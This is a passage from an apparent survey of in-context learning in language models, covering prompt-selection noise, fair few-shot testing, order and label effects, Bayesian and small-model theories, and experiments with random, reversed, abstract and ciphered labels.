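Both rules did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and the prompts they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% by chance. For models of up to about 7 billion parameters, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases it was worse by around 13%. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

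Perez and colleagues found the same problem with ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. Its developers had used labelled validation data to choose settings such as when to stop training. ADAPET averaged 77.2 on the SuperGLUE tasks with the best of 16 combinations of two settings, 73.9 with a typical combination, and 73.4 and 73.0 with the combinations the two rules picked. An older method, PET, had scored 74.1, so ADAPET's apparent improvement depended on the validation data.

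### Why a handful of examples cannot pick a prompt

If a prompt's true accuracy is p and the tester scores it on n items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1−p)/n)

When a prompt's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of its score on 16 examples is √(0.6 × 0.4/16) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points, so it will often score near 50% or 70%. If a rival prompt is 65% accurate, choosing the higher scorer will identify the better prompt only a little more often than a coin toss would. If the two prompts were scored on separate items, each would need about 750 items for the 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. Scoring both on the same items reduces this number because the prompts then share easy and hard questions.

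Choosing the prompt with the best score out of many also inflates that score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 60%, on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 69% even though it is no better than the other 19. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts share the same 100 items, as they usually do, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Scoring the winner again on new items removes this inflation.

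Perez and colleagues' own comparison is also affected, because they identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test items. Its score probably includes some luck, so the two rules may really fall short by less than 5 to 7 points. GPT-3's 21% success rate has the same weakness, since the prompt they counted as best may not always have been the best.

### Proposals for fair testing

In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) proposed principles for few-shot tests. Developers should get no validation data or unlabelled examples for the test tasks, because few-shot methods are meant for settings where data is expensive. The number of demonstrations should vary, and some labels should have more than others, as would happen in practice. Every test should include a zero-shot run. Researchers should test all methods on the same random draws of demonstrations and test items, called episodes,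 and publish the result of each episode along with confidence intervals. Others can then compare two methods episode by episode, which detects smaller differences than comparing two averages.

The number of episodes is a compromise between precision and compute. Earlier suites used from 1 to 1,000, but fine-tuning a model for each of 1,000 episodes can be impractical. The FLEX benchmark, which covers 20 datasets, uses 90.

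Perez and colleagues would go further and count every labelled example that influenced any decision, including the design of the method. They recommend that researchers list all the prompts they considered and say how they chose between them. They also recommend evaluating on the test set once, before looking at any validation score, and avoiding settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. Since outsiders cannot check most of this, Perez and colleagues suggest that benchmark organisers may need to keep large test sets private.

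More simply, Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over many plausible layouts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing at least the exact template, the generation settings, the order of items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. That rule matters because the average over prompts estimates what a user would get with an ordinary prompt, while the maximum is closer to what the model can do with a good one, provided the tester confirms that score on new items.

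### Whether order and layout still matter

The effect of order is smaller in more recent models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, using 8 to 28 demonstrations. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried ten orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when they changed the order and 2.3 when they changed the demonstrations. Accuracy generally varied less in larger models, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than to the choice of demonstrations.

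Two points is small compared with the swings of 2021, but large compared with the gains that recent models get from demonstrations. If GPT-5.2's scores vary as much as those of the models Li and colleagues tested, we cannot tell from a single set of four examples whether the gains of 0.6 to 1.5 points that Guo and colleagues measured for its direct answers are real.

Li and colleagues also found that a tester needs about 250 labelled examples to identify a nearly optimal order for the examples in a prompt. By Perez and colleagues' method of counting, an eight-shot result obtained with such an order uses 258 labelled examples. The order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another set.

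Adding demonstrations doesn't always make the score less sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) shuffled the same examples five times for two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, one of them a reasoning model. On classification tasks, accuracy hardly varied between orders once the prompt held many examples, but on reasoning tasks with worked solutions, it varied more as the number of examples grew.

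Label bias also persists in some small models. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models a single demonstration and varied its label. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After a "neutral" demonstration, about 61% of the predictions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 would have had to change for its mix of labels to match the true mix, compared with 26% with no demonstration. Mistral 7B showed no significant effect on any of the three datasets. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave every item the same label after one demonstration but reached 81% accuracy with 15, nearly level with the best model, so a one-shot test would have badly understated its ability.

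*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that models were substantially less sensitive to the prompt with one demonstration than with none, and that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the base models they came from.

For stronger models, the evidence on wording and layout is mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that left the right answer unchanged, such as adding typos, extra spaces or a persona. They ran the tests zero-shot and compared each model's original score with its worst score in each of four groups of changes. The average drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Word-level changes such as typos lowered scores the most, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. A single kind of change altered the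 ranking of the models in 63% of cases. These figures take the worst result in each group, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary prompt change.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on scores on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku tested eight reasoning models with the bare question, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor, and an instruction to reply with one letter. In that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. All of Ku's prompts were cleanly written, and GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, so the result does not contradict the drops that Romanou and colleagues measured with typos and minimal reasoning.

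Ku's smaller test shows that chance can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt. On 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% with the one-letter instruction, and the variation across the three prompts was statistically significant. On the 1,037 questions, the scores with the same two prompts were 63.2% and 62.7%.

Some of the remaining sensitivity comes from how software reads the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of telling a model how to format its answer, using 140,000 responses from four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed much more for some models than for others, and much of the change came from answers that the scoring software could not read.

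## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty over which tasks were new to GPT-3 by training small models on data they generate themselves. They then know every training task and can build test tasks that were not in the training data. Theorists have also tried to explain why training a model to predict text teaches it to use examples.

### Why predicting text could teach a model to use examples

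A document usually keeps to one subject and one form, so a model predicts its tokens better if it can infer what kind of document it is. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with short biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Ordinary biographies don't go from one person's nationality to another person's name, but each line still looks like part of a biography, which indicates what sort of fact comes next.

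Ordinary text also contains passages that look more like prompts, such as lists and runs of similar sentences. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested how much these matter by taking real training text and removing phrases that follow a similar pattern. This made in-context learning significantly worse, and did more harm than removing repeated word sequences. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the test tasks were simple.

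### Choosing among known tasks

Xie and colleagues describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Training leaves the model with a prior, meaning a probability for each task before it sees any demonstrations. The demonstrations then raise the probability of the tasks that fit them and lower the rest. The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

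Suppose a trained model gives odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the normal sentiment rule over its reverse, which labels good reviews "negative". A tester supplies demonstrations that follow the reversed rule. If about 90% of the labels in the training text were right, each demonstration is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable under the reversed rule as under the normal one.

| Demonstrations | Odds, normal to reversed | Probability of the normal rule |
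|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 10,000 to 729 | 93% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 6,561 | 60% |
| 5 | 10,000 to 59,049 | 14% |
| 6 | 10,000 to 531,441 | 2% |

It takes five examples to overturn the normal rule, so the model would appear to ignore its examples in a four-shot test but follow them in a five-shot test.

This updating works only if the reversed rule starts with some probability, because a rule that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of demonstrations. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the training distribution includes the task in the prompt. Under this account, a model can only pick among tasks it learned in training.

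Xie and colleagues tested the account on small models trained on artificial text. They defined five "concepts", each with its own probabilities for which tokens follow which, and generated 1,000 documents containing about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. Examples did not help when all the training text came from one concept, or when the models were tested on five new concepts absent from the training text. The models could use examples to choose between tasks they had seen in training, but not to learn a new one. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might manage some new tasks if it learned operations such as copying and reordering separately from the content they apply to.

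### How closely large models follow Bayes' rule

Coin flips offer a check on large models because the Bayesian answer has a simple formula. If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, then after h heads in t flips the probability of another head is

(h + 1) / (t + 2)

After seven heads in ten flips, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives an 8/12, or 67%, chance of heads on the next flip. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that large models often start with a biased expectation but then update it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips, one at a time, from coins with different biases. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often became too confident.

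*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied a stricter test, the martingale property. If a model gives heads a 60% chance, and the tester adds flips drawn from the model's own predictions to the prompt, its later predictions should still average 60%. A Bayesian learner always passes this test when the order of the data carries no information. According to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), large models fail it. The order effects that Lu and colleagues measured also conflict with the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian learner that treated the demonstrations as independent would ignore their order. The account therefore describes large models only roughly. The main dispute is whether these models can go beyond the tasks in their training data.

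### Which training data produce in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training sequence consisted of eight labelled images followed by a final image to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either store the label in its weights, which the researchers call in-weights learning, or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

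Separate tests measured in-context and in-weights learning. The in-context test used two characters that were absent from training, with four examples of each, and randomly labelled them 0 and 1, so chance accuracy was 50%. The in-weights test used characters from training with their usual labels but left the character being tested out of the examples, so the model had to rely on its weights for the answer. Chance accuracy on this test was usually 1 in 1,600.

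In-context learning appeared only under certain conditions. One was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together, as a person's name does in a news story. In the bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared three times. The data also needed many characters, each of them rare. Performance on the in-context test improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. Giving each character several possible labels and using varied drawings of it also helped. Most of these changes made in-weights learning worse.

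The two abilities could coexist when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character with rank x proportional to 1/x^α, so with α = 1 the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. At α = 1, which also roughly describes word frequencies in natural languages, the model memorised the common characters and still learned from examples of new ones.

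Accuracy on new characters was only slightly lower than on familiar ones. Chan and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that large models merely draw on examples from their training. But the new characters did not require a new procedure, because the bursty training sequences, which made up 90% of the data in most of the experiments, had already rewarded finding a matching image and copying its label. The result shows that a model can apply a familiar procedure to unfamiliar items, but not that it can learn a new rule.

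### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied few-shot generalisation on tasks where they could calculate the best possible answer. Each task was a linear rule defined by eight hidden weights, w. The model saw up to 16 examples of inputs x with answers y = w·x plus random noise, and had to predict the answer for a new input. The researchers drew a fixed pool of rules for training, varied its size, and measured the squared error on fresh examples from the pool's rules and on newly drawn rules.

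They compared the model with two ideal methods. The memorising method assumes that the rule is one of those in the pool. It averages the pool's rules, giving each a weight of exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method, ridge regression, fits a rule directly to the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

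A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 4, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt gives two examples from a new rule with slope 2: x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. The total squared error is 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so the memorising method puts almost all its weight on slope 1.

| Method | Slope used | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 1.0 | 3.0 |
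| Ridge regression | 10/5.25 ≈ 1.9 | 5.7 |
| True rule | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With up to about 64 rules in the training pool, the model performed like the memorising method. Its predictions were close to the best possible for the pool's rules and poor for new ones. With more rules, it began to beat the memorising method on new rules, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression, even on rules far from any in the pool.

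When the number of rules was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more examples of the same rules made the model more like the memorising method. Above the threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. When the researchers increased the number of weights per rule from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only to about 65,000 rules, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of weights.

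The Bayesian account requires the model to choose among the tasks it met in training, but above the threshold it was no longer doing only that. Ridge regression, though, is what a Bayesian learner would do if its prior covered all linear rules. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a prior confined to the training tasks than against Bayesian inference.

"New" also has a narrow meaning here, since every test rule was linear and came from the same distribution as the pool. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that generalising to new prompts and generalising to new tasks are different problems, and that a learned method is useful only relative to some population of tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that diverse training can let a model handle inputs or rules from regions where the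 training distribution has zero probability, and reports similar results for transformers like GPT-2.

### Generalising first, memorising later

Memorising the pool always gives the lowest training error, so it is puzzling that models learn the general method at all. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, by Turnbull and Simon, explains the general method as a stage on the way to memorisation. They studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. Its behaviour is easier to calculate than a neural network's because it does not develop its own internal features.

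Kernel regression learned simple patterns before complicated ones, in three phases. With little data, it used the average of the training rules for every prompt. With more data, it estimated the rule from the examples, roughly by adding up the inputs weighted by their answers (Σ yᵢxᵢ) and rescaling. In the single-weight case above, that sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and dividing it by 1² + 2² = 5 gives the correct slope of 2. This estimate works for almost any linear rule. With still more data, it picked up finer statistics of the training pool, which pulled its estimates towards the rules in that pool.

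Error on the training tasks fell throughout, while error on new tasks was lowest at the end of the middle phase and then rose. In a simple neural network with fixed features, error on new tasks fell after roughly 100,000 to a million training samples and rose after about 10 million.

Turnbull and Simon also question whether the number of tasks is the right measure of diversity. They trained a network with fixed features on only four rules of three weights each, chosen to average zero and to vary equally in every direction. After about a million samples the network handled new rules almost perfectly, and after a billion it still had not memorised the four rules. They also trained a 12-layer transformer on 256 rules and altered the pool's kurtosis (how heavy the distribution's tails are). Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the model generalising for the whole run.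 Their theory covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs, and they leave language to future work.

Other studies have found the same progression with different data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) used models trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each item's probability depends on the one before. Models trained on few chains memorised them. Those trained on an intermediate number first learned a general method, looking up what had followed the current item earlier in the sequence, but later switched to memorisation. Those trained on many chains kept the general method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such patterns as a trade-off in which memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex. Memorising becomes more complex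 as tasks are added, and the paper reports that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

In a small version of Chan and colleagues' experiment, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning gives way to a strategy in which the model uses the labels in the prompt, regardless of which image each belongs to, and relies on its weights for the rest. This is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. The two strategies overlapped between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the model settled on the second.

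Researchers disagree about whether generalisation can last. Raventós and colleagues trained some models four times as long, found the same threshold, and concluded that the models above it were not simply undertrained. Turnbull and Simon argue that generalising is underfitting, so enough data would eventually lead to memorisation. Gibson and colleagues suggest that some models never memorise because a network can store only so many tasks. A model with limited capacity could then generalise indefinitely, even if one with unlimited capacity would not.

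### Two scores that come apart

In all these experiments, the researchers could measure performance on new items from training tasks separately from performance on new tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) shows the two diverging in a setting closer to text. Each artificial document drew its words from one of 512 topics, and each topic was a set of probabilities for 32 words. At first the model's loss fell on both training topics and new ones. Later it kept falling on the training topics but rose on new ones. An evaluation that used only fresh documents from the training topics would have shown steady improvement.

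*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) proposes a measure of the divergence, the relative generalisation gap:

gap = (error on new tasks − training error) / training error

If the training error is 0.1 and the error on new tasks is 0.7, the gap is 6. In that model, a gap of about 5 roughly marked the boundary between memorising and generalising. The gap usually narrows as training tasks become more varied, but *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that for kernel methods it narrowed partly because performance on the training tasks got worse. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if both errors are low.

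Testing a large model on film reviews resembles measuring its performance on training tasks. To test whether a model generalises to new tasks, researchers must hold out whole tasks from training.

Cagnetta and Christensen's analysis also explains why learning curves should flatten sooner on familiar tasks. If a model has stored the topics, the number of words it needs to identify the right one grows only logarithmically with the number of topics, and its remaining error then shrinks exponentially. For a new topic, it has to estimate every word's probability from the prompt, and its excess loss shrinks only as 1/t, where t is the number of words read.

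### What does not carry over to large models

The thresholds mean little outside these experiments. Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, with a smaller transformer. They point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Linear rules left out of training are an obvious set of new tasks, but web text has no obvious equivalent because it mixes translation, recipes and legal argument in very unequal amounts. They thought their moderate threshold might mean that language models can solve many tasks quite unlike their training text, but their experiment cannot show which ones.

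A small model can also fail a few-shot test because it has not learned to read the prompt's format, even when it knows the relevant facts. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained models on artificial texts that resembled encyclopaedia entries, each stating several facts about one subject. The models learned the facts, but prompts of bare pairs, like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," produced almost no correct answers, because nothing in the wording indicated which kind of fact to give. Further training on such pairs for half of the subjects also fixed the problem for the other half. GPT-3's success with similar prompts may be partly due to the lists in its training text, which the artificial texts lacked.

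A more general obstacle is that training does not determine how a model uses examples, even with unlimited data. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show that two models can have nearly the same test loss and behave differently, which they call non-identifiability. They start from Xie and colleagues' setting, in which the ideal model learns from its prompt, and construct a second model that gives the same probabilities almost everywhere but changes the most probable answer at the end of certain few-shot prompts. These prompts are so rare in the training distribution that the change barely affects the average loss. For any margin ε, if the prompt is long enough, a second model can stay within ε of the ideal one and still get the answer wrong.

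An experiment by Reizinger and colleagues shows that the problem is practical as well as mathematical. They trained transformers on strings such as "aaabbb", which have equal numbers of a's and b's and no a after a b. They then gave the models prompts such as "abaa", in which an a already follows a b, and found that 43.7% of the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. Models with an additional training objective that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour reached the same test loss but had very different success rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' behaviour to inductive biases, the tendencies that come from a model's architecture and training procedure.

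Xie and colleagues found a similar case. On artificial text with a 50-word vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer reached a test loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of few-shot prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, however, LSTMs never did better than chance on the in-context test, so which architecture does better also depends on the training data.

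## Experiments that alter the examples in the prompt

Researchers cannot change what a large model was trained on, but they can change its prompt. If a model infers the rule for a task from the demonstrations, wrong or meaningless demonstrations should sharply lower its score. If its score stays the same, the rule must have come from somewhere else, most likely from training.

The table shows the main alterations for film reviews and the expected answers from two extreme kinds of model, one that gets its rule entirely from training and one that gets it entirely from the prompt.

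| Labels in the demonstrations | Label for "A great film" | Rule from training only | Rule from the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | positive or negative, by coin toss | Right answers | Guesses |
| Reversed | negative | Right answers | Reversed answers |
| Unrelated | foo | Guesses | "foo" for good reviews |

An ordinary few-shot test uses correct labels, so both kinds of model pass it.

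### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the task's labels. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

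Even making every label in the demonstrations wrong often did little harm. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

To find out where the gain came from, Min and colleagues altered other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, in which the model chooses the most probable label for a text. Giving only the texts or only the labels produced scores about the same as giving no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations therefore helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. One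 model that had been further trained on many tasks in few-shot form kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels.

These results suggest that the score with random labels is a better baseline for few-shot gain than the score with no demonstrations. In the first section's example, eight demonstrations raised the model's score from 60% to 75%. If it scored 73% with random labels, only 2 of those 15 points would depend on which label went with which review.

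Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples, but did if it also includes adapting to the inputs, the possible answers and the format. The researchers expected in-context learning to fail on tasks whose rule the model had not already learned in training.

The experiment does not fully support that prediction. The averages hide exceptions, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial phrases. Random labels also follow no rule, so even a model able to learn from examples would have good reason to keep its old one, as the Bayesian account predicts. Consistently reversed labels are a harder test because they define another rule.

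### Reversed and unrelated labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class but scored the answers against the correct labels. On a two-label task, a model that followed its examples would therefore score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed ones, so it gave the reversed answer about 77% of the time. The lowest score for a base version of Google's PaLM with reversed labels was 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but no lower.

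The same researchers replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. In the RTE task, models decide whether one text implies another. Two smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored near chance on it, while the largest scored over 80%. Sentiment classification was easier, and even small models did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on a task with no link to language. Each item was a list of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and a hidden linear rule determined its label. After 16 examples of each class, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance and the smaller ones at most 9. With 100 test items, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the largest model's result is clearly better than chance. That result is stronger evidence of learning from the prompt than any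 of the review tests, since these particular rules could not have been in the model's training data.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override familiar meanings appears only in large models. Later results from small models are more mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on film reviews with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. With the reversed labels, it had largely stopped applying the usual rule but had not adopted the new one.

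This test was difficult, though, because the prompt contained only eight demonstrations, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 32 for two-label tasks, and its instruction to classify the sentiment contradicted the examples. Krishna Kumar's results on duplicate questions also match the earlier findings on wrong labels. Demonstrations with reversed labels raised accuracy on that task from 40.6% zero-shot to 71.6%, not far below the 78.4% with correct labels.

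Small models can learn reversed labels, at least on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, did so on tasks about understanding a given text. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

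Instruction tuning also affects the result. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. But when the labels were reversed, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, although the base models did. Instruction tuning uses labels with their normal meanings, so it probably increased the models' reliance on those meanings.

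*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tested a remedy, fine-tuning on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Although this training included no reversed labels, the resulting models followed them much better than chance on some datasets, while the instruction-tuned models did so on none. A model that ignores reversed examples may therefore have a trained preference for ordinary meanings, and its failure does not prove that it cannot learn from a prompt. Fine-tuning on the task itself can also succeed where examples do not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuned models did significantly better.

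### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan and colleagues turned their distinction between task recognition and task learning into two measurements. They compared three conditions on 16 classification datasets.

- **Correct labels.** The prompt has natural wording and the right pairs, so the model can use both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels.** The wording and the set of labels stay the same, but the pairs carry no information. Accuracy above chance therefore measures recognition.
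- **Abstract labels.** Numbers, letters or symbols replace the labels, and the prompt has no wording that reveals the task. The model can find out which symbol belongs to which class only from the pairs, so accuracy measures learning.

In the abstract-label condition, the researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt because they found that even a label like "0" was biased towards "negative". They tested GPT-3 and Meta's open model families OPT and LLaMA, at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and with up to 32 demonstrations.

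With random labels, which test recognition, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points when given eight examples, and using larger models or more examples helped little. With abstract labels, which test learning, small models performed about the same however many examples they received, while large models improved steeply as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA also improved, but still scored lower than it did with correct labels.

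This largely reconciles the earlier results. Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations, where correct and random labels give similar scores. The gap between those scores widens with larger models and more examples. The results also support the earlier interpretation of learning curves, since only learning kept improving with more examples.

Neither measurement fully isolates the ability it is meant to test. A large model that uses the pairs will pick up false patterns from random labels, so the flat line may understate how well it recognises tasks. Scores with abstract labels may overstate learning, because a model may already separate good reviews from bad, as in the earlier example with the labels "7" and "3". Learning rose faster with model size on sentiment than on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence implies another,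 which fits the idea that the models were attaching new names to distinctions they already made. Pan and colleagues tested only classification, so their results do not cover tasks where the model has to write its own answer.

### Recognition and learning during training

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the same conditions to checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. They tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters, usually at 16 checkpoints besides the final one. Recognition and learning often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, which the researchers interpret as competition between the two.

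They counted an interval as competition if one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. Suppose accuracy with random labels falls from 45% to 43% while accuracy with abstract labels rises from 40% to 44%. The intensity is then 2/4 = 0.5, meaning that recognition fell by half a point for each point that learning rose.

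By this measure, competition occurred in 37.5% of intervals for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and 56% for the smaller MiniCPM-2B. But two scores that fluctuated independently, with no overall trend, would move in opposite directions about half the time, so these rates alone are weak evidence that one ability grows at the other's expense. The rates also depend on how closely the researchers space the checkpoints. Going from 8 checkpoints to 32 raised the rate from 12.5% to 53% for Pythia but lowered it from 62.5% to 37.5% for MiniCPM.

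Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final few-shot accuracy (correlation −0.59), but with so few models, a correlation of that size could arise by chance. In the Pythia family, where the models differ only in size, larger ones generally showed less intense competition. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has enough capacity for both abilities.

They then added together the predictions of two checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the one that was best at recognition and the one that was best at learning. The combination averaged 56.3% over the 16 datasets, compared with 44.6% for that model alone and 51.7% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Two randomly chosen checkpoints combined in the same way reached 52.7%, so about 8 of the 12 points gained came from combining two sets of predictions. The result therefore gives only limited support to the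 idea that the two abilities peak at different times. Choosing the best checkpoints also took 300 labelled examples per dataset, which Perez and colleagues would add to the shot count.

### Swapping the words with a cipher

If an experiment changes only the labels, a model can still recognise the task from the input text. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced part of the model's vocabulary in the texts with unrelated words, using one of two kinds of substitution. In the example below, the cipher affects only the word "great".

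```
Original       great film, great cast
Reversible     river film, river cast
Irreversible   river film, stone cast
```

A reversible cipher always replaces a word with the same substitute, and no two words share one. Someone with enough examples could work out that "river" means "great". An irreversible cipher picks a new random substitute each time the word appears, so there is no code to break. Both ciphers affect the same words and leave the rest readable. Whatever a model can do by recognising the task from the remaining words, it should be able to do under both, so the difference estimates what it learned from the consistent substitutions:

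learning gap = accuracy with the reversible cipher − accuracy with the irreversible cipher

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers swapped words only with others of similar frequency, since models handle common words better, and left punctuation unchanged. Whenever possible, they also chose demonstrations that contained the test item's replaced words, because a model cannot decode a substitution it has never seen.

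The table shows accuracy with 20 demonstrations, first with the irreversible cipher and then with the reversible one. The percentage beside each dataset is the share of the vocabulary that the cipher replaced.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 (+4.8) | 69.0 → 73.5 (+4.5) | 67.7 → 72.7 (+5.0) | 70.5 → 74.2 (+3.7) |
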